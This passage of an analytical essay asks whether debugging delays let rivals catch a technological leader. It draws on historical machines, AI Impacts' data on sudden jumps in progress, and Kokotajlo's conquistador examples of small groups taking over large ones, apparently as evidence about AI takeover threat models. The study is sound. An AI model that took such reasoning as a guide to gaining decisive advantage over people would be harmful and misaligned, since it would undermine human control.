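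Engineers don't search at random either, and McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Engineers can use a new theory to work out which of the 100,000 attempts are worth making. But the same review describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which logic circuits evolved toward set goals, and complex circuits appeared only after moderately complex ones. That fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

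An experience curve measures progress by units produced, so the pace of progress depends on how fast total output grows. A factory that doubled its total output every month would halve its costs in about three months, while one that doubled it every five years would take over 15 years. Machines that copied themselves would move along the curve very quickly, as long as their makers could also test changes that fast.

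### When the opponent adapts

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble the way people will use the system. Bishop and Bloomfield considered what happens when they don't. Suppose a program has ten modes of use with 100 faults in each, and engineers have tested each mode for 37,000 hours. If users then start using it in an eleventh way, with 100 faults of its own, the testing time t for that mode is zero. The formula N/(et) then gives no limit on the failure rate, so the system could fail immediately.

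Something like this happened with the telephone exchange. It was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the simple limit required, but later it failed more often at times, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites with different equipment and patterns of use. Waymo runs new tests when it makes changes of this kind. When it began driving a new model of car in July 2026, it put human specialists back on board, and it tests its cars on motorways in each new city before it takes passengers there.

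Unlike customers or traffic, an enemy deliberately looks for a system's faults. A fault that causes an accidental failure once in 368,000 hours hardly matters in ordinary use, but an enemy who discovers how to trigger it can cause a failure every time. In the worst case of the earlier example, the control system runs for 1,000 hours between accidental failures after 42 years of testing, but it still has 368 of its 1,000 faults for an enemy to find.

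An enemy can also create conditions the system has never operated in. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of foil strips, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. The radars had guided the city's defenders through earlier raids, but none of those raids had used foil on this scale. The Germans changed their tactics within weeks, and the British then faced new defences.

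Military planners can ask their own people to play the enemy, but those people can try only the countermeasures they think of. Surprise helps the leader because rivals can't adapt to a weapon they have never seen, so conditions in a first attack may be fairly close to those in the leader's tests. The rivals' defences will also be untested against the new weapon, so they may fail. After the first attack, however, survivors can study how the weapon works. To stay dominant, the leader would have to find and repair the remaining faults before its opponents learned to exploit them.

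## New machines that lost to cruder rivals

Arthur C. Clarke's 1951 short story "Superiority" is the best-known fictional version of the argument about debugging. In it, a space fleet keeps giving up weapons that work for more advanced ones that don't work yet. The narrator, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *A cautionary tale of trying to leap-frog at expense of proven tech* (2019), blames his side's defeat on "the inferior science of our enemies". Clarke took the idea from Germany's V-2 rocket programme, according to Arthur Clarke Fansite (2007).

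Real machines have also lost to cruder ones, but usually for several reasons at once. These cases support the argument only where the machine's faults, and the time it took to fix them, helped the rival win. A shortage of fuel, trained crews or machines would have hurt even a perfectly reliable design.

### The atmospheric railway

In 1844 Isambard Kingdom Brunel, one of Britain's leading engineers, persuaded the South Devon Railway to do without locomotives. A locomotive has to move its own weight as well as the train's, and on a steep hill it can use more power moving itself than pulling the carriages. Brunel wanted to place steam engines beside the track, about every three miles, to pump air out of an iron tube between the rails. The outside air would then push a piston along the tube, and the piston would pull the train. An arm connected the piston to the train through a slit in the top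 of the tube. A long leather flap, sealed with grease, kept the slit closed until the passing piston pushed it open.

Stationary engines seemed to offer large savings over locomotives. *The Life of Isambard Kingdom Brunel, Civil Engineer* (1870), by the engineer's son Isambard Brunel, put the cost of power from a stationary engine at less than a quarter of the cost from a locomotive. On a slope of 1 in 75 at 60 miles an hour, a locomotive would cost 13 times as much to do the same useful work.

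The system had already run for months without interruption at Dalkey in Ireland. That line was only 1¾ miles long, as Mike Higginbottom notes in *Not one of Brunel's best ideas* (2016), while the South Devon line was to be about 50 miles. Brunel argued that each further two-mile section would work as well as the first, so the chance of a breakdown would rise only in proportion to the length. This is right for faults that affect one section at a time, but the worst fault was in the leather, which ran the whole length of the line.

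Passenger trains began running on the system between Exeter and Teignmouth in September 1847, and in February 1848 it took over the entire service as far as Newton Abbot. Passengers had a smooth ride without soot. In one week of September 1847, the new trains caused 28 minutes of delay but made up 62 minutes that locomotives had lost on other parts of the journey.

The cost was much worse than the punctuality. Air leaked in past the flap, so each passing train used the equivalent of 865 horsepower, when Brunel could reasonably have expected 300. The leaks also made the engines start pumping earlier, which gave the air more time to get in. The engines burned so much coal that each unit of power cost at least three times the forecast. Pulling a train therefore cost nearly nine times what Brunel had calculated, and two and a half to three times what it would have cost with locomotives.

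Frost stiffened the leather flap and drought dried it out. More seriously, the iron plates that strengthened the flap rusted where they touched damp leather, and the rust drew out the tannin that holds leather together. By the time Brunel discovered this in June 1848, the flap needed replacing all the way from Exeter to Newton Abbot, which would cost about £25,000. He thought coating the plates with zinc would prevent the damage, and he still expected running costs to fall substantially. But the contractor would not guarantee a new flap, and locomotives took over the whole line in September 1848, a year after the first passenger trains.

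Faults caused by ageing are especially slow to find because testing many copies briefly, which works in Bishop and Bloomfield's model, doesn't reveal them. For example, a month of running with twenty miles of leather might not show what would happen to it in a year.

The faults also made one another harder to repair. Engineers knew how to improve the pumping engines, but the leaks kept them in such constant use that nobody could stop them for alterations. Locomotives worked independently, so if one broke down the railway could send another. When the flap froze during the first winter, a locomotive pulled the trains, according to Exeter Memories. Locomotives also became more powerful for their weight within a few years of Brunel's decision.

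Unsolved engineering problems explain most of this failure, but money and timing also contributed. A boom in railway shares had collapsed, so the company struggled to pay for a second attempt. The telegraph that should have warned the engine houses of late trains barely worked until the end. The company never used the system on the steep hills west of Newton Abbot, where it would have had its greatest advantage over locomotives. Daniel Gooch, who was in charge of the Great Western Railway's locomotives, thought Brunel was so confident of improving the system that he "shut his eyes to the consequences of failure".

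### The Panther tank at Kursk

Germany developed the Panther in response to the T-34, a Soviet tank that surprised its army during the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. The T-34 had sloped armour, wide tracks and a better gun than most German tanks. Some German officers wanted to copy it exactly. Womack (1997), in *Testing and Fielding of the Panther Tank and Lessons for Force XXI*, quotes General Heinz Guderian as explaining that this was impossible because German industry could not make the T-34's aluminium diesel engine fast enough and lacked the raw materials for comparable steel. Germany therefore had to design its own tank, even though it had captured T-34s to study.

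The German Panther tank had a powerful long-barrelled gun and thick sloped armour at the front. The committee that chose the design in May 1942 cared most about whether the manufacturer could start mass production by December. It also wanted a tank good enough to offset the Soviets' larger numbers. By the spring of 1943 the first Panthers broke down so often, mainly in the gears that drive the tracks, that the army sent all of them back for rebuilding. A second round of repairs began in June, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Panther first fought at Kursk in July.

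On 4 July one regiment had 200 Panthers. Two days later 40 were ready for action, and by the evening of 10 July only 10 were still facing the enemy. People often blame breakdowns for this collapse, but the Dupuy Institute's *Appendix II* (2021) sets out two German reports that disagree about the causes. A quartermaster counted 76 losses by 10 July, 54 of them mechanical. The regiment's own report, from August, accounted for all 200 tanks:

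| State of the Panthers on 10 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Facing the enemy | 10 |
| Hit and burned out | 23 |
| Burned out on the way to the front | 2 |
| In workshops with damage from guns or mines | 56 |
| In workshops with technical faults | 44 |
| Back from repair or soon to return, cause not recorded | 65 |

The Dupuy Institute considers the quartermaster's count incomplete. By the regiment's figures, the enemy had disabled at least 79 Panthers and mechanical trouble at least 46. History of War's *Panzerkampfwagen V Panther Ausf D* describes the two causes as about equally important.

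The T-34 broke down too. The Soviet 2nd Tank Army had 238 working T-34s on 16 July. None had broken down on the march to the starting positions, but 71 broke down in battle by the end of the month (Tank Archives, 2017). That is 30% of the T-34s in 16 days, compared with at least 23% of the Panthers in about six days. The Panther's figure would be about 55% if mechanical faults also accounted for the 65 unexplained repairs. The T-34 was clearly more reliable, but its crews were also used to breakdowns.

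Soviet factories had built about 1,000 T-34s before the invasion, so their engineers had had two years of war to find its faults. They also kept the design simple and standardised the parts, which let them build the tank in huge numbers. Even a Panther that never broke down would have struggled against Soviet numbers, minefields and anti-tank guns. One regiment could hardly have decided a battle in which Germany used well over 2,000 tanks and assault guns. Womack also blames hurried training, tactics that did not suit the new tank, and poor supply and repair.

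Most of the Panther's design faults were fixed by early 1944, about a year after production began, according to Wikipedia's *Panther tank*. An average of 37% of Panthers were fit for use by the end of 1943 and 54% in 1944, according to Weapons and Warfare. The track gears never became reliable. Even on the last main version, they typically wore out after 150 kilometres, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Panther Ausf. G*. But by then the Panther had become a formidable defensive weapon, since tanks don't have to drive as far in defence.

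### The Me 262 against piston fighters

The Messerschmitt Me 262 was the first jet fighter to enter service, and it was about 100 miles an hour faster than the best Allied piston fighters. A prototype flew successfully on jet engines in July 1942. The German air force did not accept the first 17 aircraft until April 1944 (Hush-Kit, *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262*, 2022), and some of those were still pre-production models.

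Military Wiki's *Junkers Jumo 004* gives engine trouble as the main reason for the jet's delay, rather than Hitler's wish to use it as a bomber, which is the popular explanation. In 1943 the blades in a series of engines began to vibrate, and the problem lasted until December. Max Bentele, a specialist in blade vibration, solved it by tapering the blades more, shortening them by one millimetre and lowering the engine's speed from 9,000 to 8,700 revolutions a minute. Finding these small changes took months, and full production had to wait until 1944.

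The engine's short life had a different cause, which was Germany's shortage of the chromium and nickel that go into heat-resistant steel. The makers had to use substitutes such as ordinary steel coated with aluminium. More testing could help them choose the best substitute, but it could not end the shortage. In tests the engine had run for 50 hours between overhauls. In service it needed an overhaul after 10 hours and replacement after 25, according to HistoryNet, although Hush-Kit regards 10 hours as the worst case. Even at 25 hours, a jet that flew for an hour a day would have needed new engines about once a month.

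Piston fighters beat the Me 262, a German jet fighter, mainly through numbers and tactics. Its engines responded so slowly to the throttle that a pilot coming in to land could not easily speed up again, and Allied fighters learned to wait near the airfields. Bombing had also left Germany short of fuel, which limited pilot training. German pilots still claimed to have shot down more than 500 Allied aircraft with the jet. With plenty of fuel and experienced pilots, they would have shot down more, even with the same engines.

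Germany also had less time than the contest with piston fighters suggests, because Britain was developing its own jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor. The Meteor first flew in March 1943 and reached a squadron in July 1944. The Me 262 had first flown about eight months before the Meteor, but that lead was far too short because the first deliveries took another 21 months. Engine trouble was one of the main reasons for the delay. The case supports the argument about fielding time better than the idea that piston fighters were the sounder weapon.

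### Guided missiles over Vietnam

By the 1960s American planners expected missiles to replace guns in air combat, and the early F-4 Phantom, their main fighter over North Vietnam, had no built-in gun. It carried Sidewinder missiles, which homed in on the heat of an enemy's engine, and Sparrow missiles, which followed radar waves that the fighter bounced off its target. The Sparrow had a longer range and a larger warhead, and it could attack in cloud and from any direction. Many of the Phantom's opponents were MiG-17s, older and slower aircraft that relied on cannon.

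From June 1965 to September 1968, American pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles and achieved about one kill for every ten attempts, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), produced by a team under Captain Frank Ault. CSBA's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield* reports that 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16%) and 27 of 340 Sparrows (8%) hit their targets in the bombing campaign of those years.

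Ault's team split a Sparrow missile shot into steps and estimated how often each step succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives the shot's overall chance of success.

| Step | New from the factory | Fleet tests in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew does its part correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
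| Fuze sets off the warhead | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All of them | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The Sparrow missile's success rate fell by more than half before it reached combat. Missiles that worked when new had to withstand transport, storage, carrier landings and repeated flights under a wing. The control system in the newer version of the Phantom failed every five to ten hours on average. Its built-in test identified the correct unit to replace only 18% of the time, so technicians went back to trial and error.

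The table also shows that faulty equipment was a larger problem than poor training. If crews had done as well in combat as in the factory tests, the success rate would have risen from 13% to about 19%. If the equipment had worked as well as it did when new, with no improvement by the crews, the rate would have been about 39%. Some of the equipment's failures, though, came from using it for the wrong job. Engineers had designed the missiles to hit large bombers flying straight at high altitude, but crews over Vietnam fired them at small fighters turning hard near the ground, after a delay of about five seconds while the radar and missile got ready.

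The simpler Sidewinder did better. Once it was on the aircraft, the crew could check it by shining a torch at its nose and listening for a tone. Ault's team attributed its higher success rate to a less complex design that depended less on other equipment. They noted that years of work on the Sparrow's performance had left its reliability about as low as before. They recommended freezing the designs and working on reliability, even at the expense of most further improvements in performance.

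Training and rules also made the missiles less effective. Fighter squadrons spent much of their time bombing ground targets, and on a test range even experienced pilots took about half their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have hit. American rules often required crews to identify a target by eye before firing, which kept them from using much of the Sparrow's range. Ault's report led to the creation of the Navy's fighter school, TOPGUN, and by the end of the war the Navy was shooting down about 12 aircraft for each one it lost.

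The missiles had hardly improved by then. CSBA gives success rates of 11% for the Sparrow and 19% for the Sidewinder in 1972 and 1973. Much better training had changed the results before anyone solved the technical problems. In the 1991 Gulf War, the rates were 51% and 67%. The Sidewinder was already reliable in 1982, when British pilots hit with most of those they fired in the Falklands War, but the Sparrow took about 25 years after its first poor combat results to reach a 50% hit rate.

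Unreliable missiles reduced the American advantage in air combat over Vietnam but did not eliminate it. In the early years, American pilots still shot down two aircraft for each one they lost, according to War on the Rocks, compared with ten in the Korean War. North Vietnam's newer MiG-21s also carried missiles, a Soviet copy of an early Sidewinder. The United States lost the war for reasons that had little to do with air-to-air missiles.

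### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers in 1952. It flew well over 100 miles an hour faster than piston airliners, and high enough to avoid most bad weather. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* puts the Comet five years ahead of the competition. It first flew in July 1949, five years before Boeing's jet prototype, whose first flight Ephemeral Treasures' *A Comet Falls* dates to July 1954.

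Three Comets broke up in the air within a year, killing 99 people. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* lists the crashes: near Calcutta in May 1953, near Elba in January 1954 and near Naples that April. The court that investigated the Calcutta crash blamed a thunderstorm. After the Elba crash, the airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified everything they thought might have caused it. The Comets returned to service in March, before anyone knew the real cause, and the Naples crash followed about two weeks later.

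Engineers then repeatedly pressurized and depressurized the cabin of a complete Comet in a tank of water. Each cycle took minutes rather than the hours of a flight, so the aircraft aged much faster than it would in airline service. After about 3,000 cycles, a crack appeared near a window and quickly spread, as The Engines of Our Ingenuity describes. The designers had overlooked how stress builds up around rivet holes. According to New Atlas, the failure did not begin at the corners of the Comet's square windows, although those corners were highly stressed and many people later blamed the windows.

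De Havilland tested a section of the cabin before the Comet carried passengers, and it lasted far longer than the aircraft that later crashed. But the company had first pumped the same section up to twice its normal pressure to show that it was strong enough. This slightly stretched the metal at the weakest points, which accidentally made the section less likely to crack than the cabins it was supposed to represent. The test therefore led the company to overestimate how long those cabins would last.

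New Atlas estimates that the accidents set de Havilland back more than four years. A redesigned Comet began flying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707. De Havilland had been five years ahead, but took nine years to get from a first flight to an airliner that stayed in service. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) covers the crashes. The makers of the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 had meanwhile learned from the crashes and designed their aircraft to survive a crack in one part. Those two airliners took most of the sales.

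Piston airliners benefited only while the Comet was out of service, and the aircraft that finally beat it was another jet, the Boeing 707. The 707 was also much larger and could fly farther. The first Comets carried 44 passengers for 2,500 miles and could not cross the Atlantic without stopping for fuel. Boeing could share some of its development costs with a military tanker based on the same prototype. Even without the crashes, de Havilland might have lost much of the market to a bigger American aircraft.

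Still, this case fits the argument better than the others. The leader had a clear head start and no shortage of fuel, materials or trained crews. A hidden fault used up most of its lead, and its rivals avoided the fault without having to discover it themselves. Their aircraft suffered metal fatigue too, though. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) covers crashes of Boeing's B-47 bomber in 1958 and of a 707 in 1977.

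### What a list of failures leaves out

All five machines are well known partly because they failed. Five such stories would be just as easy to find whether one new machine in ten failed on its first use or nine in ten did. The cases can therefore show how debugging can take away a leader's advantage, but not how often it does. The list leaves out machines that worked well from the start and machines so unreliable that their makers gave up before using them, so cases are missing on both sides of the argument.

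People also notice the faults of a new machine more than those of a familiar one. Brunel complained about this when the directors of the South Devon Railway asked for continuous reports of his system's mishaps. He told them that a daily account of locomotive mishaps "would ruin the locomotive system, if it were new". The Panther's breakdowns at Kursk are famous for the same reason, while few people have heard of the 71 T-34s that broke down later that month.

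Most of these technologies won in the end, though their cruder rivals were better for a few years, or in the Sparrow's case for a few decades. Jets replaced piston engines in front-line fighters within about a decade of the Second World War, and on long airline routes soon afterwards. Guided missiles became the main weapon in air combat. Only the atmospheric tube disappeared, though electric railways later revived Brunel's principle of powering trains from distant engines.

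A delay of that length can still use up a leader's head start, but a leader that keeps its old machines running until the new ones are reliable is much less likely to be beaten in the meantime. Clarke's fleet lost because it gave up its old weapons too soon. Brunel made a similar mistake when he designed most of the line for a single track, with steeper slopes than he would otherwise have chosen. The locomotives that replaced his system then had to work on a railway unsuited to them.

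## Large technical jumps and whether they brought dominance

The Panther and the Comet were only moderately better than the machines they competed with. A far larger jump might overwhelm rivals even if the new machine often broke down. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, compiled the fullest record of such jumps. It studied how often other technologies had improved abruptly to learn whether AI might do the same.

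### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. It left about fifty unexamined or unfinished. The rest led to 37 trends (38 in the final count), including ship size, cotton ginning and computer chess.

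AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by working out how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new level, then subtracting the time that actually passed. In its example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the progress came 95 years early. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and a longer one as large. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

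Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that caused large robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
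| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of people and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
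| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Five more events caused moderate robust jumps: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 jet, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Another 48 events appeared to be at least ten years ahead of past trends, but those trends were too sparse or noisy to confirm this.

A jump equal to many years of earlier progress can be a small improvement. The Washington Monument was only about 6% taller than Lincoln Cathedral, but by this method it came more than a century early, because builders had gone over 500 years without beating the cathedral's height. That result is not robust. The figures also depend on the shape the researchers assumed for the earlier trend. Explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons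 took them to 4,500 times. That jump is worth about 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, and nearly four million if it was linear. On a steepening curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, because warships were growing so fast by the 1850s.

Jumps were more common in less important measures. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Penicillin caused no such jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, and even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power.

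### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts found at least one large robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It treats this figure as a loose upper limit because it sought out technologies that people thought had jumped.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also investigated ship sizes for the project, tried to avoid that bias by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading a little about each technology, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list) and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. From this he estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump, and a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that do.

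Sempere's list has its own biases. People who write histories of technology remember the inventions that changed things, and Sempere admitted that his interest in jumps might make him see too many. Someone from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of his 50 technologies and found jumps in three, whereas Sempere had marked nearly all eight as plausibly big jumps. The commenter also pointed out that some of his entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies and so are more likely to include a jump.

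Even the lower estimate is too high to dismiss large jumps as impossible. But neither that estimate nor AI Impacts' study shows who gained from them.

### Jumps that brought little power

Superconductors, like pyramids and bridges, could not be used to conquer a rival, but they are still a good example of a technical jump that gave its pioneers no lead. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers at IBM in Zurich found a ceramic that worked slightly above that temperature and published the discovery. A year later, a different team made the big jump by finding a related ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin.

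Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry enough coal to reach India or Australia without refuelling. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The shipyard bid £370,000, but the real cost was £750,000, according to EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern*. An explosion during sea trials in September 1859 killed six men. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern*, the hull survived thanks to Brunel's watertight compartments, but no dock or harbour of the time could handle a ship that big. The owners had given up by the time the Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the canal can't be why the ship failed, although the museum notes that it made the long route round Africa obsolete.

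They ran it across the Atlantic instead, lost money for years, and sold it to a telegraph company for £25,000 (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Leviathan Great Eastern*), about 3% of what it had cost. No one built a larger ship for around forty years, which is an enormous lead by the usual measure of lead time. But the ship needed ports, passengers and repair yards that its makers did not control, which is Hanson's point about self-sufficiency.

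The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, and its shells rose 25 miles. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. It killed about 250 people, and Germany lost the war that autumn. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. If so, the jump came from a change in what the German army wanted, and its rivals had no need to catch up.

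The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable mattered much more, but it was slow and it broke. Before then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The cable lasted about a month. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, it left the factory with faults and the laying machinery damaged it. Wildman Whitehouse, who ran the electrical work, then applied high voltages that damaged it further. The company dismissed him less than two weeks after the first messages, according to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*.

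The replacement for the first working cable came eight years later. Makers spent part of that time learning to manufacture and lay cable more carefully, but most of the delay came from a lack of support after the early failures. An attempt in 1865 ended when the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles. The *Great Eastern* laid the successful cable in 1866, and messages were crossing within a day of the ship's arrival in port.

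### How steady progress causes a sudden jump

Several of these jumps followed years of gradual improvement in something else. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet at a time. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have beaten the trend in ship speeds by about six years, too little to count even as a moderate jump.

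Aeroplanes then gained speed and range. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly 120 miles an hour. That is four times the Wrights' speed, which takes an average improvement of only about 9% a year over 16 years. Because no earlier aeroplane had the range to cross, all 16 years of improvement showed up in the Atlantic record at once.

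A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to cross such a threshold, because its range depends on its speed. If it launches at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees, its range is *R* = *v*²/*g*, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2, or √(*gR*/2). For a crossing of 1,600 miles, that is about 7,900 miles an hour. A slower missile would have fallen into the sea, so the first one to get across had to be about seven times as fast as the Fairey Delta 2, which set an airspeed record of 1,132 miles an hour in 1956.

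This weakens the premise that power always increases gradually. A slightly worse aeroplane can fail to cross the Atlantic at all, even though Christiano may be right that someone usually builds a slightly worse version first. A technology that crosses a threshold can also take less time to field, because earlier versions have already exposed many of its faults. Alcock and Brown's bomber came from an industry that had spent the First World War finding faults in aeroplanes, so much of the debugging was done before the jump.

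A threshold helps the leader only to a limited extent, though. Crossing the Atlantic once is much easier than crossing it reliably with a load, and regular passenger flights by aeroplane across it began only in 1939. Rivals can also see a threshold coming. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. They would have needed to know which trend to watch and to have the figures, which are harder to get when a rival's programme is secret.

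### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the strongest evidence against the argument that debugging limits how fast a new technology can bring dominance. The United States used the bomb in war three weeks after its first test, and it had never tested the Hiroshima design in full.

That bomb worked like a gun. It fired one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel at another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass, the amount needed for a runaway chain reaction. The designers had fired such guns with harmless metal in place of the uranium, and had measured how uranium behaved as it got close to critical. They relied on theory for the rest, partly because they had only about enough uranium-235 for one bomb and a full test would have used it up.

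The scientists had hoped to use a gun for plutonium too, but measurements in 1944 showed that reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons. These would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. The scientists had to switch to a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from every side. They trusted this design so little that they tested a complete device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. A second bomb of that type destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August.

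So good theory did replace the final trial of the uranium bomb, as Drexler's argument would predict, but only for the simpler of the two designs and after many trials of the parts. The simpler design also used too much material to fill an arsenal. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of uranium for an explosion equal to around 15,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, whose more efficient design could fill an arsenal but needed a final trial, got around 21,000 tons from about 6 kilograms of plutonium, or roughly 14 times as much per kilogram.

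Grace gives several possible reasons why the jump was so large. Nuclear fission releases a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass to sustain itself. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. These conditions may be rare, but they could occur again.

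Japan announced its surrender within a week of the second atomic bomb. By then it had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, American raids had burned many of its cities, and the Soviet Union had declared war on it the day before the Nagasaki bombing. The bombs may have decided when the war ended, but they were not used against an undamaged great power.

The United States then had no nuclear rival for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. That should have been enough time to achieve dominance if debugging were the main obstacle, but the Americans had too few bombs. According to figures declassified later, the stockpile was 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in 1948. The bombs were stored as parts, a trained team needed about two days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them.

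In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The American stockpile did not pass 1,000 bombs until 1953. If dominating the Soviet Union took about that many, the United States needed about eight years to field them and had a lead of four. Nobody knows the right number, but fifty bombs were evidently too few to keep Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

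The American government also never tried to use its nuclear monopoly to disarm other countries by force, and it declined to threaten war when some people urged it to do so while it still could. Grace separates attaining dominance from using it, but that distinction is hard to apply here because a government that wanted world power might have built bombs faster after 1945. With a ten-year lead, the United States would have had more than 2,000 bombs, and the first hydrogen bombs, before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

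The atomic bomb supports the conclusion that a breakthrough rarely brings lasting dominance, but it doesn't support the usual explanation that first versions are unreliable. Most of the delay came from making uranium and plutonium, building bombers and training crews.

### The first intercontinental missile

The Soviet R-7 missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. It first flew successfully in August 1957, and the United States launched Atlas, its first intercontinental ballistic missile, the same year.

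The R-7 was a much better space rocket than a weapon. It burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not leave it ready to fire, and preparing it took many hours. It stood on huge concrete pads in the open that bombers could easily hit, and the Soviet Union never had more than about half a dozen of them. Atlas first flew its full range more than a year after the R-7 did, but entered service at about the same time.

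By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had well over a hundred intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had a few dozen. The Soviet Union had made the jump first but fell behind within about five years. This was partly because the satellite that an R-7 carried into orbit in October 1957 alarmed the American public, and the US government spent heavily to close a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. A spectacular first success can hurt the leader more than it helps if its rival has more money and the leader isn't ready to produce the weapon in quantity.

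Here engineering difficulty did help prevent dominance, because the first version was too awkward to field in large numbers. But better engineering might not have changed the outcome. American bombers could already reach the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, and a few missiles could not have destroyed all the bombers.

### Conquest with mature technology

One reader of Sempere's estimate argued that what matters is whether a change is sudden for the people who have to respond to it, not whether it shows up as a jump in a graph. European ships had improved over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered them suddenly.

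Kokotajlo uses conquests of this kind to argue that a small group can overpower a much larger one without an overwhelming technical advantage. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three of them:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of over 200,000 people.
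- **Francisco Pizarro** arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** helped plan Portugal's seizure of the main ports of the Indian Ocean in 1506 and had taken many of them by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

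Kokotajlo thinks better technology helped the conquerors win but was not the whole explanation. He argues that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He also credits the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing round Africa, taking ports and building forts, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

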